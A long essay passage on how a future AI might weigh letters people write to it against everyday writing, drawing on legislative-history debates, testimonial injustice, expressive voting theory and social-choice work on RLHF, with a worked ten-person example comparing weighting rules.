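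Textualists also argue that Congress and the president approved only the text, so nothing else is law. They worry that judges can pick whatever they like from a large and contradictory legislative record. *Leviathan and Interpretive Revolution* says Scalia and his allies saw that record as full of claims that politicians and lobbyists could easily insert. The published debates can include statements by members who weren't in the chamber, and members can revise what they said before it appears. Textualists also hope Congress will write clearer laws if it knows judges won't read anything else.

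In *Exxon Mobil v. Allapattah* (2005), the Supreme Court thought it had found a clear case of a statement planted to influence courts. Federal courts can hear many lawsuits between citizens of different states only if enough money is at stake, now more than $75,000. Under an older decision, every member of a group that sued together had to meet the minimum separately. In 1990 Congress passed a law that, on one reading, required only one member to meet it. But the House committee's report said the law wasn't intended to change the old requirement.

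Three law professors who had helped draft the law later wrote that its text did overturn the older decision, and that the legislative history was "an attempt to correct the oversight". Five justices took this as an admission that the drafters had tried to amend a law through a report, and they refused to give the report significant weight. They also noted that the drafters had based the law on an earlier working paper whose authors expected and welcomed the overturning of the decision. The majority quoted another judge's description of using legislative history as "looking over a crowd and picking out your friends".

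Justice John Paul Stevens disagreed. He called the passage in the report a "virtual billboard of congressional intent" and argued that busy members of Congress rely on such reports when they vote. He thought the professors meant only that people might read the text too broadly, so a clarification was useful. He accepted that people can manipulate legislative history but saw little reason to suspect that here.

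The passage was strategic in that its drafters wanted judges to read it and act on it, but it was also excellent evidence that they wanted to keep the old requirement. The dispute was over whether a few people's statement showed what Congress as a whole wanted. Letters to future AI raise the same difficulty whenever an author moves from "I" to "we". The 2023 letter is good evidence that its writers wish to survive. When they tell the AI what most people would happily do for it, they are more like a committee member speaking for the rest of Congress.

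### Ranking statements by their checks

Katzmann replies to the textualists that judges can rank the sources. He puts committee reports at the top, along with reports from conference committees, which settle the differences between House and Senate versions of a bill. He ranks statements by the members managing the bill next, and speeches by members who had nothing to do with it last.

The ranking depends on who would notice a false statement and what they could do about it. Committee reports generally circulate at least two days before debate and can include dissenting members' views, and other members use them to decide how to vote. A committee member who misleads colleagues will have less influence over the next bill, while a member who inserts a speech nobody heard into the record risks much less.

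Katzmann also turns one of the textualists' arguments around, saying that judges who may not look at how an ambiguous law came about have more freedom to choose the meaning they like, because fewer facts limit them. An AI that refused to read any strategic writing would have similar freedom, since it would still have to interpret shopping lists and complaints about trains, which are compatible with many views about how people want to live.

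Even conference committee reports, which rank highest, can be unreliable. Katzmann recounts how a footnote in one report seemed to apply a tax rule for manufacturers to people who write books. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had sat on the committee, couldn't remember the subject coming up, and neither could the other members he asked. He guessed that staff had added the footnote because they thought it described existing law. The chance to object to a statement is therefore reassuring only if potential opponents noticed it.

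The criticism changed how some people behaved. When others wanted to put a compromise into a committee report instead of the bill, Representative Barney Frank reportedly stopped them by saying "Justice Scalia". Giving this kind of evidence less weight can therefore reduce the incentive to plant it, at least when the writers care mainly about judges. Katzmann doubts that ignoring legislative history altogether would make laws much clearer, since Congress often leaves a law vague to get enough votes or because the problem is hard. Most judges start with the text and give legislative history a supporting role, treating it with what Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg called "hopeful skepticism".

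### What an AI could borrow

Agencies and courts have learned to ask who really produced a statement. Danna Oderman's son recognised a forgery because he knew how his mother talked. An AI could similarly check a letter attributed to someone who died long ago by comparing it with their other writing. This will work less well as language models get better at imitating people, especially those who published a lot. Independent evidence, such as when and how a text first appeared, may then be more useful than its style.

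ACUS has suggested submitting one comment with many signatures, which would also let an AI count people instead of copies. But a signature doesn't always mean agreement, as the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training showed.

The AI would also have to keep reasons and numbers separate. But while an agency reads an engineer's explanation to learn about valves, an AI that already understood valves would read it to learn what the engineer cared about and what would change their mind. It couldn't dismiss a bad argument as easily as an agency can, because the mistake may explain why someone made the request.

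Preferring statements that opponents could contest makes most sense for claims about other people. Anyone who reads a letter can dispute its description of humanity, but Fred's claim that he would like to live in the mountains is harder for others to dispute. The forum where the 2023 letter appeared is also a much weaker check than a committee, because most of humanity never saw the letter and the people who wrote it didn't need to stay credible for a later bill.

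Some of what courts and agencies do makes sense only because they decide under law. Scalia objected that "we are governed by laws, not by the intentions of legislators", but an AI following Yudkowsky's proposal has no enacted text to apply and is looking for intentions. An agency can ignore the number of comments without ignoring the public, because elected politicians have already decided what the agency is for. If the 12,000 people named in the pension comments had all been alive and sincere, the Department of Labor could still have set their numbers aside, but an AI that did the same would have missed 12,000 people's wishes.

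The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle objects that Congress is a "they" and not an "it", so it has no single intention to find. Katzmann replies that people attribute intentions to companies and towns all the time. The objection is far more serious for eight billion people than for the 535 members of Congress, but Yudkowsky's AI can hold back when it is unsure. A judge has to rule for one side or the other, so even a doubtful committee report may be better than nothing. The AI has less need to rely on a suspicious letter, particularly if the author is still alive and it can ask them.

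## Who loses a voice if such writing is discounted, and who if it is not?

Many of today's letter writers may die before anybody builds an AI that cares what they wanted, and the AI couldn't question them then. If it discounts their letters, some of them lose the only say they could have had. It would be ignoring some of the people who thought hardest about the future because they tried to tell it what they wanted.

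Such people are likely to go unheard whether or not they write to the AI, because it discounts what they say in the hope of influencing it and has nothing to read if they keep quiet. Some wishes are also hard to find in other sources. One correspondent was uneasy that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) might let a majority override rights that should hold whatever anyone thinks. Yudkowsky replied that an AI would have to ask the people who believe in such rights, because the belief "isn't recorded anywhere else".

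A rule that ignored strategic writing would also ignore people who write to tell a future AI not to recreate them. Kagan-Kans points out in The American Scholar that people who don't want to be recreated should never write anything, because any text might help the AI do it. But the AI might not recognise silence as a refusal, so the clearest way to refuse is to tell it.

### When disbelief is unjust

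The philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, describes the wrong people suffer when prejudice leads a hearer to give them too little credibility. Her main example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a young black man in 1930s Alabama, is on trial for raping a white girl. His lawyer shows that the attacker led with his left fist, but Robinson's left arm is disabled. When the prosecutor asks why he used to do chores for the girl without pay, Robinson answers truthfully that he felt sorry for her. The white jurors can't accept that a black man might pity a white person, so his answer makes them trust him less.

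A letter writer could face a much milder version of this. If the AI treats every admission of weakness as a tactic to win its trust, honest writers have no way to show that they are honest.

But not every discount is an injustice in Fricker's sense. She thinks hearers should give a speaker as much credibility as the evidence that they are telling the truth supports, and that hearers can get this wrong innocently. In one of her examples, an ethicist looks up an academic who works on medical ethics, sees his name listed online under medical sciences and takes him for a doctor. When he criticises a theory in ethics, she therefore gives his opinion less weight than it deserves. Fricker calls this an unlucky mistake. If the ethicist had searched carelessly, Fricker would blame her for that but still wouldn't call it a testimonial injustice, because no prejudice was involved.

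By this standard, an AI could discount letters without wronging anyone if it had compared thousands of them with what else it knew about their writers and found that the letters typically exaggerated by a certain amount. It would be acting more like the jury if it assumed that people who write to AI are cranks, and kept assuming this about a writer whose letter matched forty years of diaries. An AI could also be prejudiced against what people say. It might find the wish for machines to replace humanity so strange that it doubted anyone who expressed it, however strong the evidence that they meant it.

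Fricker also argues that credibility, unlike wealth, isn't a good to be shared out fairly, because its supply isn't limited. Believing one person doesn't normally require disbelieving another. Much of the silencing objection's force comes from treating credibility and influence as the same thing, but influence over what an AI does with land or energy is limited. Suppose an AI doubts Fred's claim that he would give up everything else for forests. It should conclude that he cares less about forests, and more about other things, than he claims. That is no reason to give Fred a smaller share of the decision than his neighbours, and an AI that counted persons rather than texts could disbelieve half of what he wrote without reducing his share.

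### Interested parties

Letter writers might complain that discounting their letters commits the fallacy of circumstantial ad hominem. *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* explains that this means responding to a position by alleging that its holder has a selfish motive or a bias. *Ad Hominem*, a page for students, gives the usual reason for calling this a mistake. We decide whether to accept an argument, so we should worry about our own conflicts of interest, and the arguer's are a distraction. The 2023 letter's argument about property rights is equally good or bad whether or not its authors want to live.

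*Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* argues that no such fallacy exists, and separates arguments from statements that we accept on someone's word. In one of its examples, an executive of the Fur Council of Canada wrote to a Canadian newspaper about the actress Brigitte Bardot, who was campaigning against the seal hunt. The executive listed her French convictions for inciting hatred and asked whether she was really a champion of compassion. Questioning her standing was relevant, since the press had reported no arguments from Bardot, only an appeal, and had covered it mainly because she was famous. The same reply would have been a poor answer to an argument.

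An AI that wants to know about letter writers is mostly in the position of Bardot's audience, because most of what it wants from them is testimony about themselves. It has only the 2023 authors' word that they would be kind to a superintelligence in their power, so it should consider that they had a reason to say so. It doesn't need their word about property rights, but that isn't what it is reading the letter to learn. The warning against ad hominem attacks therefore protects letter writers less than they might hope.

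The warning is more useful against a rule that gives strategic writing no weight. *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (Krabbe and Walton, 1993) analyses attacks which claim that a person's situation makes it inappropriate for them to hold a certain view or make a certain criticism. People who make these attacks are trying to exclude the other person from the discussion instead of weighing what they said. Ignoring everyone who wrote to an AI would do the same, whereas a partial discount still lets the AI learn something from them.

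### What else the AI knows

How much an author loses depends on what other evidence the AI has. If it can model a living person's mind accurately, as Yudkowsky envisioned, that person loses nothing when it ignores their letter, because the model already includes whatever led them to write it.

Yudkowsky also considers cruder methods. Very accurate simulations of people might themselves be people, and avoiding that could limit how well an AI can predict any individual. It might still predict with 99% confidence that 78% to 82% of humanity would agree to something, which he thinks might be enough for emergencies. A single letter would hardly affect such a figure, whether the AI took it at face value or ignored it. The estimate would still capture common wishes, but it could easily miss one that only a few thousand people hold.

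The loss can be much larger for the dead. In an earlier example with invented numbers, the reader's only evidence was a letter, which raised its estimate that the author wanted AI to take over eventually from 10% to 82%. Suppose the author also kept a diary, and people who want this are 20 times as likely to have written its contents as people who don't. The diary alone raises the estimate to 69%, and the letter then raises it to about 99%, as long as the two are independent evidence. Ignoring the letter lowers the estimate by 72 percentage points in the first case and about 30 in the second.

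On most subjects, people leave evidence of what they want in writing that isn't aimed at AI, such as diaries, treatises, novels and wills. A woman who left her house to a bird sanctuary could have left it to her family, so her will is good evidence that she cared about birds. But it is unlikely to mention whether she would want a machine to copy her mind, or how much of the galaxy should stay empty. Few people have had any reason to write about such things except to an AI or to other people who worry about AI.

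The silencing objection is therefore strongest for people who have unusual wishes about AI or the distant future and whom an AI can know only through their writing. Someone who asks an AI never to reconstruct them could lose a great deal if it ignores their letter, while someone who asks it to spare humanity loses almost nothing, because so many others want the same.

Infants, people with advanced dementia and animals can't write letters. Yudkowsky worries that an AI extrapolating only what a six-month-old baby wants might produce a sort of super-infant that never became a recognisable human adult. He would let the combined wishes of humanity settle such cases, as well as whether chimpanzees should become citizens. Their treatment would then depend on what other people want for them. Ignoring Chakrabarti's plea for ecosystems would remove some evidence of how much people care about other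 species, though letters from a few enthusiasts are a poor guide to how much everyone else cares.

### People who never write

Gwern's comparison of writing with voting raises the opposite worry, that people who don't write get no vote. Gwern blames much of their reluctance on short-sightedness and fear, but *You Should Write More Online* also mentions sensible reasons for keeping quiet. Software can identify anonymous authors by their style, and some people object on moral grounds to companies training AI on their text. People who keep quiet for these reasons aren't indifferent to the future. The risks of writing are also unequal, since a woman hiding from a violent former husband has more to fear from being identified by her style than a well-known essayist does.

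Other people never consider writing. Fricker describes groups who are free to vote but tend not to, sometimes because they share the idea that "People like us aren't political". She calls this informal disenfranchisement, and thinks it makes their interests politically expendable even though no particular person is excluding them. Far more people must think that writing to superintelligences is not for people like them. The letters discussed so far are in English, and many of their writers are researchers, economists or essayists who were already interested in AI. To join them, a person has to have heard of the idea, be able to write, have the time, and believe that an AI might care what they think.

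Few people use even much more familiar ways of being heard, such as commenting on proposed US rules. The problem is worse in a language such as Uyghur, where state media may have written a sizeable share of the web text.

Discounting letters does little to help people who don't write them. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 50 write to an AI about whether machines should replace the ferry crew. Forty of the 50 are in favour, as are 285 of the 950 who don't write. Support is therefore 80% among the letter writers but about 33% in the whole town. Even if every letter is sincere and the AI interprets each one perfectly, it would be wrong to assume that the other 950 people agree with the writers. Giving the letters half as much weight would make the AI less sure of the 80% figure, but it still wouldn't know the true level of support.

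A cautious AI that leaves a question open when it can't tell what people want could even favour those who write. Suppose one old man has written ten pages about how he would like to spend his last years, and his neighbour has written nothing. The AI might arrange things as the first man wished and leave open how the neighbour should spend his last years. Only the first man would then get what he wanted, even though the AI had treated them as equals in principle.

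Silence is also hard to interpret. *Expressive Political Behaviour* (2011), a survey of research on why people vote, contrasts two explanations for not voting. If people vote to change the result, moderates should abstain more, because they care little which of two similar candidates wins. If people vote to express support, those with extreme views should abstain more, because no candidate is close enough to their views. One study found that people with extreme views were as likely to vote as moderates, but the survey criticises its design and cites other work in favour of the second explanation. An AI that received no letters from a group could not tell from that alone whether its members were content with what others had asked for or thought that nobody like them would ever be heard.

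The written record may also make humanity look nicer than it is. Yudkowsky considers whether only 20% of people might care about kindness and fairness in the way he hopes. That would be enough to account for the famous good deeds people retell, and ordinary people rarely appear in history books. He thinks this unlikely but says his only evidence is intuition. Letters to AI, with their pleas for justice and nature, could mislead an AI in the same direction.

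### More say for the wise

Someone might defend the imbalance by arguing that people who write long letters have thought more about the future and so deserve more influence. Samantha Atkins made a similar suggestion to Yudkowsky, that the best vision of the future might belong to a rare individual or group. He strongly disliked weighting people's wishes by their wisdom and kindness, which he said "smacks of disenfranchisement".

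Yudkowsky's main difficulty with relying on the wise is that somebody has to decide who they are. If the programmers choose the test, they are "taking over the world by proxy". He also doesn't think the AI should look to whoever considers themselves wise. The only judge he would accept is a majority of everyone's extrapolated wishes, so the AI would have to consult everybody anyway. The wisest people alive may also not be wise enough, so the AI would have to work out what they would think if they were wiser. Yudkowsky asks why an AI that can do this for them shouldn't do it for everyone.

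This argument counts against giving extra influence to people whose letters are long, thoughtful or well written, since these qualities are crude measures of wisdom and also favor people with education and free time. The AI can still learn more about an author from a thoughtful letter than from a hasty one. But as the example of the two old men shows, knowing one person's wishes better can lead the AI to give that person more influence, unless it also tries to learn what everyone else wants.

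### Wishes about other people's lives

Some people worry that their own writing could have too much influence. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says the only part of writing for AI that really appeals to him is the chance of shifting an AI towards his values, and even this gives him the creeps. He divides values into a substructure, such as freedom, fairness and education, and a superstructure, the ways of life people build on it. He thinks an AI would need the right substructure before it even considered asking people what they want, so his help there would come too late. By definition, he shouldn't impose the superstructure on anybody.

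He isn't entirely satisfied with this answer. If everyone in the year 3000 wants to abolish love, he wonders whether he should "claim a ballot and vote no". He also asks whether he could stop his descendants from writing bad poetry, even if they are far more intelligent than he is and a superintelligence can find no objective basis for his taste. An acquaintance who planned to train AIs on great works of literature and ethics invited him to recommend a book, but he couldn't think of one.

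Yudkowsky imagines Americans from 1800 looking at the country in 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most would recoil from marriages between black and white people, and some might even wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to this. If letters stating their considered views had bound later generations, they would have prevented changes that most people now think were plainly right.

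It matters whether a letter is about its author's life or other people's. A request never to reconstruct the author affects hardly anyone else, and an AI could respect it without deciding whether the author's philosophy is correct. A request that nobody in the year 3000 should live without love affects billions of people who can't answer back. An AI could treat that letter as good evidence of what its author valued and still give it little influence over those people's lives. The author wouldn't lose a voice unfairly, because those people will have to live with the result.

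This line can't settle every case. Someone who asks an AI never to allow slavery is also making a demand about other people's lives, and Alexander's substructure would presumably include that demand. All of humanity may well agree on it, so the AI would rarely need the letter to learn that people want this.

### Does a small chance of influence make people honest?

A person who thinks a letter will almost certainly have no effect has little reason to lie in it, but also little reason to get it right. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky's *Democracy & Decision* (1993) explores this problem for elections. Caplan, in *Expressive Voting*, lecture notes based largely on their book, sets out the reasoning. Voters care partly about what a policy would do for them, its instrumental value I, and partly about what their vote says about them, its expressive value E. They get the expressive value whoever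 wins, but their vote brings about the policy only if it decides the election, which happens with probability p. They therefore vote for policy A over policy B if:

$pI_A + E_A > pI_B + E_B$

When p, the chance that one vote decides the outcome, is tiny, people vote almost entirely on expressive value. Caplan imagines a vote on going to war with a hated enemy. Voting yes makes each person feel patriotic, which is worth $100 to them, but a war would cost each of them $100,000. They vote yes whenever p is below one in 1,000, so in any large country everybody votes for the war and ends up $99,900 worse off.

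Letters could mislead an AI in the same way. One reply to the 2023 letter asked AI to keep a few thousand people and sterilise the Earth. It may have been satisfying to write, but its author might be horrified if an AI granted the request. Turchin, however, put the effect of publishing his letter at about 1%. A voter with a 1% chance of deciding the vote on the war would expect to lose $1,000 by voting yes, so they would vote no. Someone who believes a letter might work likewise has good reason to consider what would happen if it did.

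But that belief also gives them a reason to distort what they say they want. *Expressive Political Behaviour* compares a politician's election speech with conversation at a dinner party. The politician wants votes and may say whatever wins them, including different things to different audiences. A dinner guest's support for a policy has no effect on whether it happens, so the guest may praise something they would never choose if the decision were theirs. A greater chance of influence therefore makes writers more careful, but also more strategic and less frank.

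The survey also describes someone who writes to a local newspaper to complain about something local. They may do it to vent, or to side with others who complain, even if they know that nothing will change. The survey suggests that people come closest to their true view when they consider both what a choice means and what it would do, and it doesn't treat either the expressive or the instrumental view as the true one. Suppose a committee member would choose X for its results and Y for what it symbolises. If she could decide alone, she would weigh both and might choose X, Y or a compromise. As more members join, her vote has less effect on the outcome, and beyond some point she will vote for Y.

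If an AI gathered wishes from eight billion people, each person's statement would have little influence on the result, as in a very large committee. But the AI might still learn something useful from expressive statements, because coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is partly about who people wish they were. If someone votes for Y because a generous person would choose it, that is good evidence that they would like to be generous, but much weaker evidence that they would be happy with Y.

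Robin Hanson and Tyler Cowen, the economist who advises people to write for AI, doubt how far the theory applies. They argue that a vote's expressive value should also fall with its chance of changing the outcome. People don't feel like heroes when they give a penny to charity, so it's unclear why they would feel heroic about a vote that almost certainly changes nothing. Caplan replies that Brennan and Lomasky's account fits better with how people really think, and invites readers to check their own feelings. This exchange isn't much evidence either way.

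A small chance of influence may also matter more than it seems to. In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), Toby Ord gives a lower limit on the chance that a single vote decides an election. Roughly, the argument assumes n voters and an underdog with a probability q of winning. The underdog wins in about half of the n possible results, so these have an average probability of about 2q/n. If the probabilities rise to a single peak on the favourite's side and then fall, a tie is at least as likely as any of these results, so its probability is at least about 2q/n. (If the peak is on the underdog's side, the same reasoning gives an even higher limit.)

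In an election with a million voters and an underdog who has a 10% chance of winning, the chance that one vote decides the result is one in 5 million. If electing the better candidate would be worth $50 to each of the million people, a vote for that candidate is worth about $10 to the public but only a thousandth of a cent to the voter. *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* similarly argues that voting to affect the result can be rational if the average social benefit is at least twice what voting costs the individual and the chance of being decisive is high enough. Letters to an AI would work much the same way if it gave each of n people about 1/n of the say in something that affects all of them. A writer who cares about other people would then have a reason to be careful, but a selfish writer would have almost none.

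The effort put into writing matters too. In a passage reproduced in *Quotation of the Day* (2019), Brennan and Lomasky write that because voting requires almost nothing of the voter, it probably encourages "extremes of expression, both altruistic and malicious". They suspect that the secret ballot may encourage the malicious kind more. Most letters to AI are signed with a name, or at least a pseudonym the writer cares about, so one might expect them to lean towards the altruistic extreme, and most do. But Turchin's forty pages took far more effort than a vote, and few people would work that hard on a passing whim. An AI should worry more about whims in letters that took no effort, such as the template people can save to their phones.

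### Asking instead of waiting

An AI or its developers could also ask people who would never write what they want. In the town with the ferry, interviewing 100 people chosen at random would give an estimate within about 9 percentage points of the truth 95% of the time, if everyone agreed to answer. The estimate from 50 letters is wrong by 47 points. Random selection would also prevent anyone from improving their chances of an interview by writing a thousand letters.

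Stanford's deliberative polls on automated decisions and AI agents, held in the autumn of 2025, are a step in this direction because the organisers recruited people instead of waiting for them to write in. However, the participants discussed rules for systems that companies already sell or soon will. Someone's view on whether an agent should need permission before spending their money doesn't reveal whether they would want to live for a thousand years.

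Surveys share some of the weaknesses of letters. One answer among hundreds has little effect on the result, so people may say what sounds generous or tough. If they learn that an AI will act on the average answer, they also have a reason to exaggerate. Interviewers could reduce the first problem by asking about decisions that would be up to the person. People are likely to give more thought to "Would you want an AI to look after you when you are old?" than to "Should AI look after the old?", especially if the interviewer then asks what would change their mind.

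Surveys also miss rare wishes. If one person in 10,000 wants something, a random sample of 1,000 people has only about a 10% chance of including anyone who wants it. People with such wishes may still have to write a letter to be heard.

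## How do the possible weighting rules compare on one example?

An AI that has both letters and everyday writing as evidence needs a rule for combining them. Different rules can give very different answers from the same texts, as an invented example shows.

Suppose ten people each have a wish for how much wild nature future AI should leave untouched, on a scale from 0 to 10. On reflection, six would want 3 and four would want 8, so the average is 5.0. But few of them have reflected. Each has left ten casual texts, such as complaints about mosquitoes and plans for a bigger shed, which suggest a wish of about 3.

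Ana and Ben, two of the four who would want 8, have thought about it and have each written 100 letters to future AI. They ask for 10, hoping to raise the result. Their letters explain that they grew up beside a marsh that a developer later drained. Carla and Dev, the other two, grew up beside the same marsh and mention it now and then, but have never written to an AI.

### Five rules

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
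|---|---|---|
| Count every text equally | (100 × 3 + 200 × 10) / 300 | 7.67 |
| Discard the letters | (10 × 3) / 10 | 3.0 |
| One weight per person, letters at face value | (2 × 10 + 8 × 3) / 10 | 4.4 |
| One weight per person, exaggeration corrected | (2 × 8 + 8 × 3) / 10 | 4.0 |
| Extrapolate from the letters to similar people | (4 × 8 + 6 × 3) / 10 | 5.0 |

Counting every text gives such a high result because Ana and Ben wrote 220 of the 300 texts. If they had written one letter each, the result would have been 3.14, and if they had written 20 each, it would have been exactly 5.0, but only by luck.

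Discarding the letters gives 3.0, which is what the six want but far from what the four want. The casual texts are honest, but their writers weren't thinking about the question. The only two people who had thought about it said so in the discarded letters.

With one weight per person, the reader lets Ana's and Ben's letters replace their casual texts, since the letters are more considered. Taking the letters at face value then results in two mistakes in opposite directions. Taking Carla and Dev to want 3 instead of 8 lowers the average by 1.0, and taking Ana and Ben to want 10 instead of 8 raises it by 0.4. Correcting the exaggeration in the letters removes only the second mistake, which had partly offset the first, so the average becomes less accurate even though the letters are read more accurately. A reader that moved 59% of the way from Ana's and Ben's casual texts to their letters, using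 the best committed discount from Frankel and Kartik's example, would get 3.8. If Carla and Dev had written similar letters, the corrected reading would have given exactly 5.0 and the face-value reading 5.8.

Extrapolating means using the letters to learn why somebody might come to want 8. The reader finds the same reason in Carla's and Dev's remarks about the marsh and concludes that they would want 8 too. Only extrapolating estimates what people would want if they thought about it, as CEV requires. But it also needs the correction for exaggeration. Without it, the reader would assign a 10 to all four and get 5.8.

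### If nobody else agrees with the writers

Suppose instead that Carla and Dev mention the marsh just as often but remember it mainly for the mosquitoes, and on reflection would want 3. The true average is then 4.0. The reader has the same texts, so each of the five rules gives the same result as before. The table adds a rule of asking all ten people directly, after giving them time to think.

| Rule | Result | Error if Carla and Dev agree with the writers | Error if they don't | What the reader must know |
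|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every text | 7.67 | +2.67 | +3.67 | Only what the texts ask for |
| Discard the letters | 3.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | Which texts are aimed at AI |
| One weight per person, face value | 4.4 | −0.6 | +0.4 | Who wrote each text |
| One weight per person, corrected | 4.0 | −1.0 | 0 | Authorship and how much people exaggerate |
| Extrapolate | 5.0 | 0 | +1.0 | Authorship, exaggeration and who resembles whom |
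| Ask everyone | 5.0 or 4.0 | 0 | 0 | How to reach people and get honest answers |

In this case, extrapolating attributes views to two people who would reject them, and the corrected reading is exactly right. A reader that thought the two cases equally likely could count Carla and Dev halfway, at 5.5 each, for an average of 4.5. That estimate would be off by 0.5 in either case, so its average squared error would be 0.25, compared with 0.5 for both the corrected reading and full extrapolation. Face value does almost as well, at 0.26, but only because Ana and Ben happened to exaggerate by about the right amount.

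### Counting people instead of texts

Developers already combine many people's judgments when they train models on human feedback, usually without openly choosing a weighting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this a "hidden ballot in the loss function" (the loss function is the formula that training tries to minimise). If every comparison counts equally, people who supply more comparisons have more influence, just as Ana and Ben do when every text counts.

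*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) has the closest published match to one weight per person. They divide each rater's contribution by the number of comparisons that rater made, and call this "one person, one voice". In the ten-person case, this would give 4.27 instead of 4.4, because Ana's and Ben's casual texts would still count a little towards their own averages.

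Sana and colleagues also correct for who took part. They use sortition, the kind of lottery that selects members of citizens' assemblies, to draw a panel of 145 raters who match the US population on seven traits, including age, religion and education. One version of their method trains only on the panel's comparisons. The other uses everyone's comparisons but weights each rater by their chance of selection, so people from groups with too few raters count for more. They tested small Llama models against 75 principles that a representative American panel had drawn up earlier. Both versions did better than training on all the data unweighted, even though the first discarded some of the comparisons.

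Counting people works only if the reader can tell who wrote what. Suppose Ana and Ben sign each of their 200 letters with a different invented name. The reader sees 210 people, 200 of whom want 10, and the average rises to 9.67. If the reader can't check identities, counting people is worse here than counting every text, because each fake author counts as much as a real person who left ten texts.

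Merging similar texts is a poor substitute. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes a related problem in training. When the answers that people compare include many near-copies of one answer, the copies can change the scores of all the others. One remedy weights each answer by how different it is from the rest, so that copies share their influence. This makes sense for answers, but people often agree. A reader that merged all texts making the same request would be left with one request for 3 and one for 10, which average 6.5, and would lose the count of how many people wanted each.

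Even knowing exactly what all ten people want doesn't guarantee a result of 5.0. Suppose each person compares three options, leaving 3, 5 or 8 untouched, and always prefers the one closest to their own wish. The six who want 3 then prefer 5 to 8, and the four who want 8 prefer 5 to 3. Halpern and colleagues explain that the standard training method, in an idealised form, ranks options by how often they win against a randomly chosen alternative. This is essentially the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. Here 3 wins 60% of its comparisons, 5 wins 50% and 8 wins 40%, so a model trained to maximise this score would choose 3.

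The four people's comparisons would look the same whether they cared a great deal or hardly at all. Under certain assumptions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one reveals enough about how preferences vary to distinguish an indifferent population from a bitterly divided one. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

### Removing the reason to exaggerate

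A reader can correct for exaggeration only if it knows roughly how much there is. In the ten-person case, misjudging both writers' true wishes by one point changes the corrected average by 0.2. The extrapolated average changes by 0.4, because the reader repeats the mistake for Carla and Dev.

Some methods try to remove the reason to exaggerate, so that no correction is needed. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating each person's preferences separately and then combining them with openly stated weights. It also gives a test of whether people can gain by misreporting. Given everyone else's answers, each person has a menu of results that their own answer could bring about. Answering honestly is always best for them if the rule gives them their favourite result on that menu and they can't add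 to it.

Averaging fails this test, as it did when Fred was asked how much land should stay wild. If Ben honestly says 8 and the other eight people count as 3, Ana's answer can bring the average to anywhere from 3.2 to 4.2. An honest 8 gets her 4.0, but she prefers 4.2 and has to say 10 to get it.

One alternative is to hold ten yes-or-no votes, each on whether to leave one more unit of land alone. Ana can't gain by voting to protect the last two units if she doesn't want them protected, and she can't give her vote more weight by exaggerating. On reflection, all ten people would vote to protect the first three units, four would vote to protect the next five, and nobody would vote to protect the last two. Majority voting protects three units. A rule that protected any unit with at least four votes would protect eight. Neither rule gives 5.0, because the votes record whether people want each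 unit protected but not how strongly they want it.

Another way is to draw one person at random and do what they want, which social choice theorists call a random dictatorship. Ana then has no reason to say 10, since she might get 10. If everyone had reflected, the average result over many draws would be 5.0. If Ana and Ben wrote honest letters and the others left only casual texts, the average would be 4.0. That matches the corrected reading, but the reader wouldn't have to measure anyone's exaggeration. The drawback is that any single draw gives 3 or 8. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that one model can have the same average effects on people's welfare as the random draw, provided each person's preferences are a weighted sum of features the model can represent.

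Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) aim for something similar in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. They point out that if slightly over half of people prefer one option to another, standard training can produce a model that always chooses the majority's option. They want the chance of choosing each option to match the share of people who like it best, so in a choice between 3 and 8, the model would ideally choose 3 in 60% of cases and 8 in 40%. Their method also limits what any group can gain by misreporting, depending on the group's size. It estimates these shares from the comparisons, without labels for group membership. But someone still has to make sure the comparisons represent people fairly. If all 300 texts were entered as though they came from 300 people, two thirds of people would seem to favour more wilderness.

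None of these methods helps with letters people have already written. Ana and Ben wrote 10 because they expected exaggeration to work, and switching to a lottery later can't remove the exaggeration from their letters. The reader also can't use these methods to learn what Carla and Dev would want. The strategyproof method by Kleine Buening and colleagues, for example, assumes that the people who give feedback are representative of the population, but people who choose to write letters rarely are.

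### Guessing for people who haven't said

Extrapolating requires judging who resembles whom. Researchers face this problem in practice on platforms where thousands of people vote on one another's proposals. Nobody can read every proposal, so most votes are missing, and some platforms use software to fill them in.

In *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) hid some of the real votes from fourteen consultations, on subjects ranging from taxation to the future of Europe. They had several kinds of model predict the hidden votes, then checked whether the completed results still represented the group accurately. A method can predict most individual votes correctly and still misrepresent the group. In one of their illustrations, a model predicts 75% of the hidden votes correctly, but a proposal's approval falls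 from 80% to 40%.

The method that was best at predicting individual votes was only middling at preserving the overall pattern. No method produced plausible approval rates for at least 95% of the proposals in any consultation. For the three consultations that recorded people's backgrounds, Lequeu and colleagues also measured the error for the group whose approval of each proposal the model misjudged most. Even with the best method, this error averaged about 22 percentage points. Part of it may be noise, since some consultations had only about six votes per proposal. The only language model they prompted to guess votes was Qwen3-8B, a small one, so a future AI could do much better. But more votes from each person hardly improved the estimated approval rates overall, which suggests that more data alone won't solve the problem.

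Simple ways of filling in missing answers can give badly wrong results when only enthusiasts answer. Polis, one of the best-known of these platforms, replaces each missing vote with the average vote on that proposal before sorting participants into opinion groups. If a reader did this with considered wishes in the ten-person case, it would average only Ana's and Ben's answers and conclude that everyone wants 8.

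The reader can also get the average right while getting individual people wrong. Suppose it correctly decides that two silent people would want 8 but picks the wrong two. It is then wrong about four of the ten people, but the average is still 5.0. This might be tolerable for CEV, because Yudkowsky says the AI is trying to extrapolate what a population wants, not what any one person wants. But if the AI were deciding what to do with each person's own garden, picking the wrong people would matter a lot.

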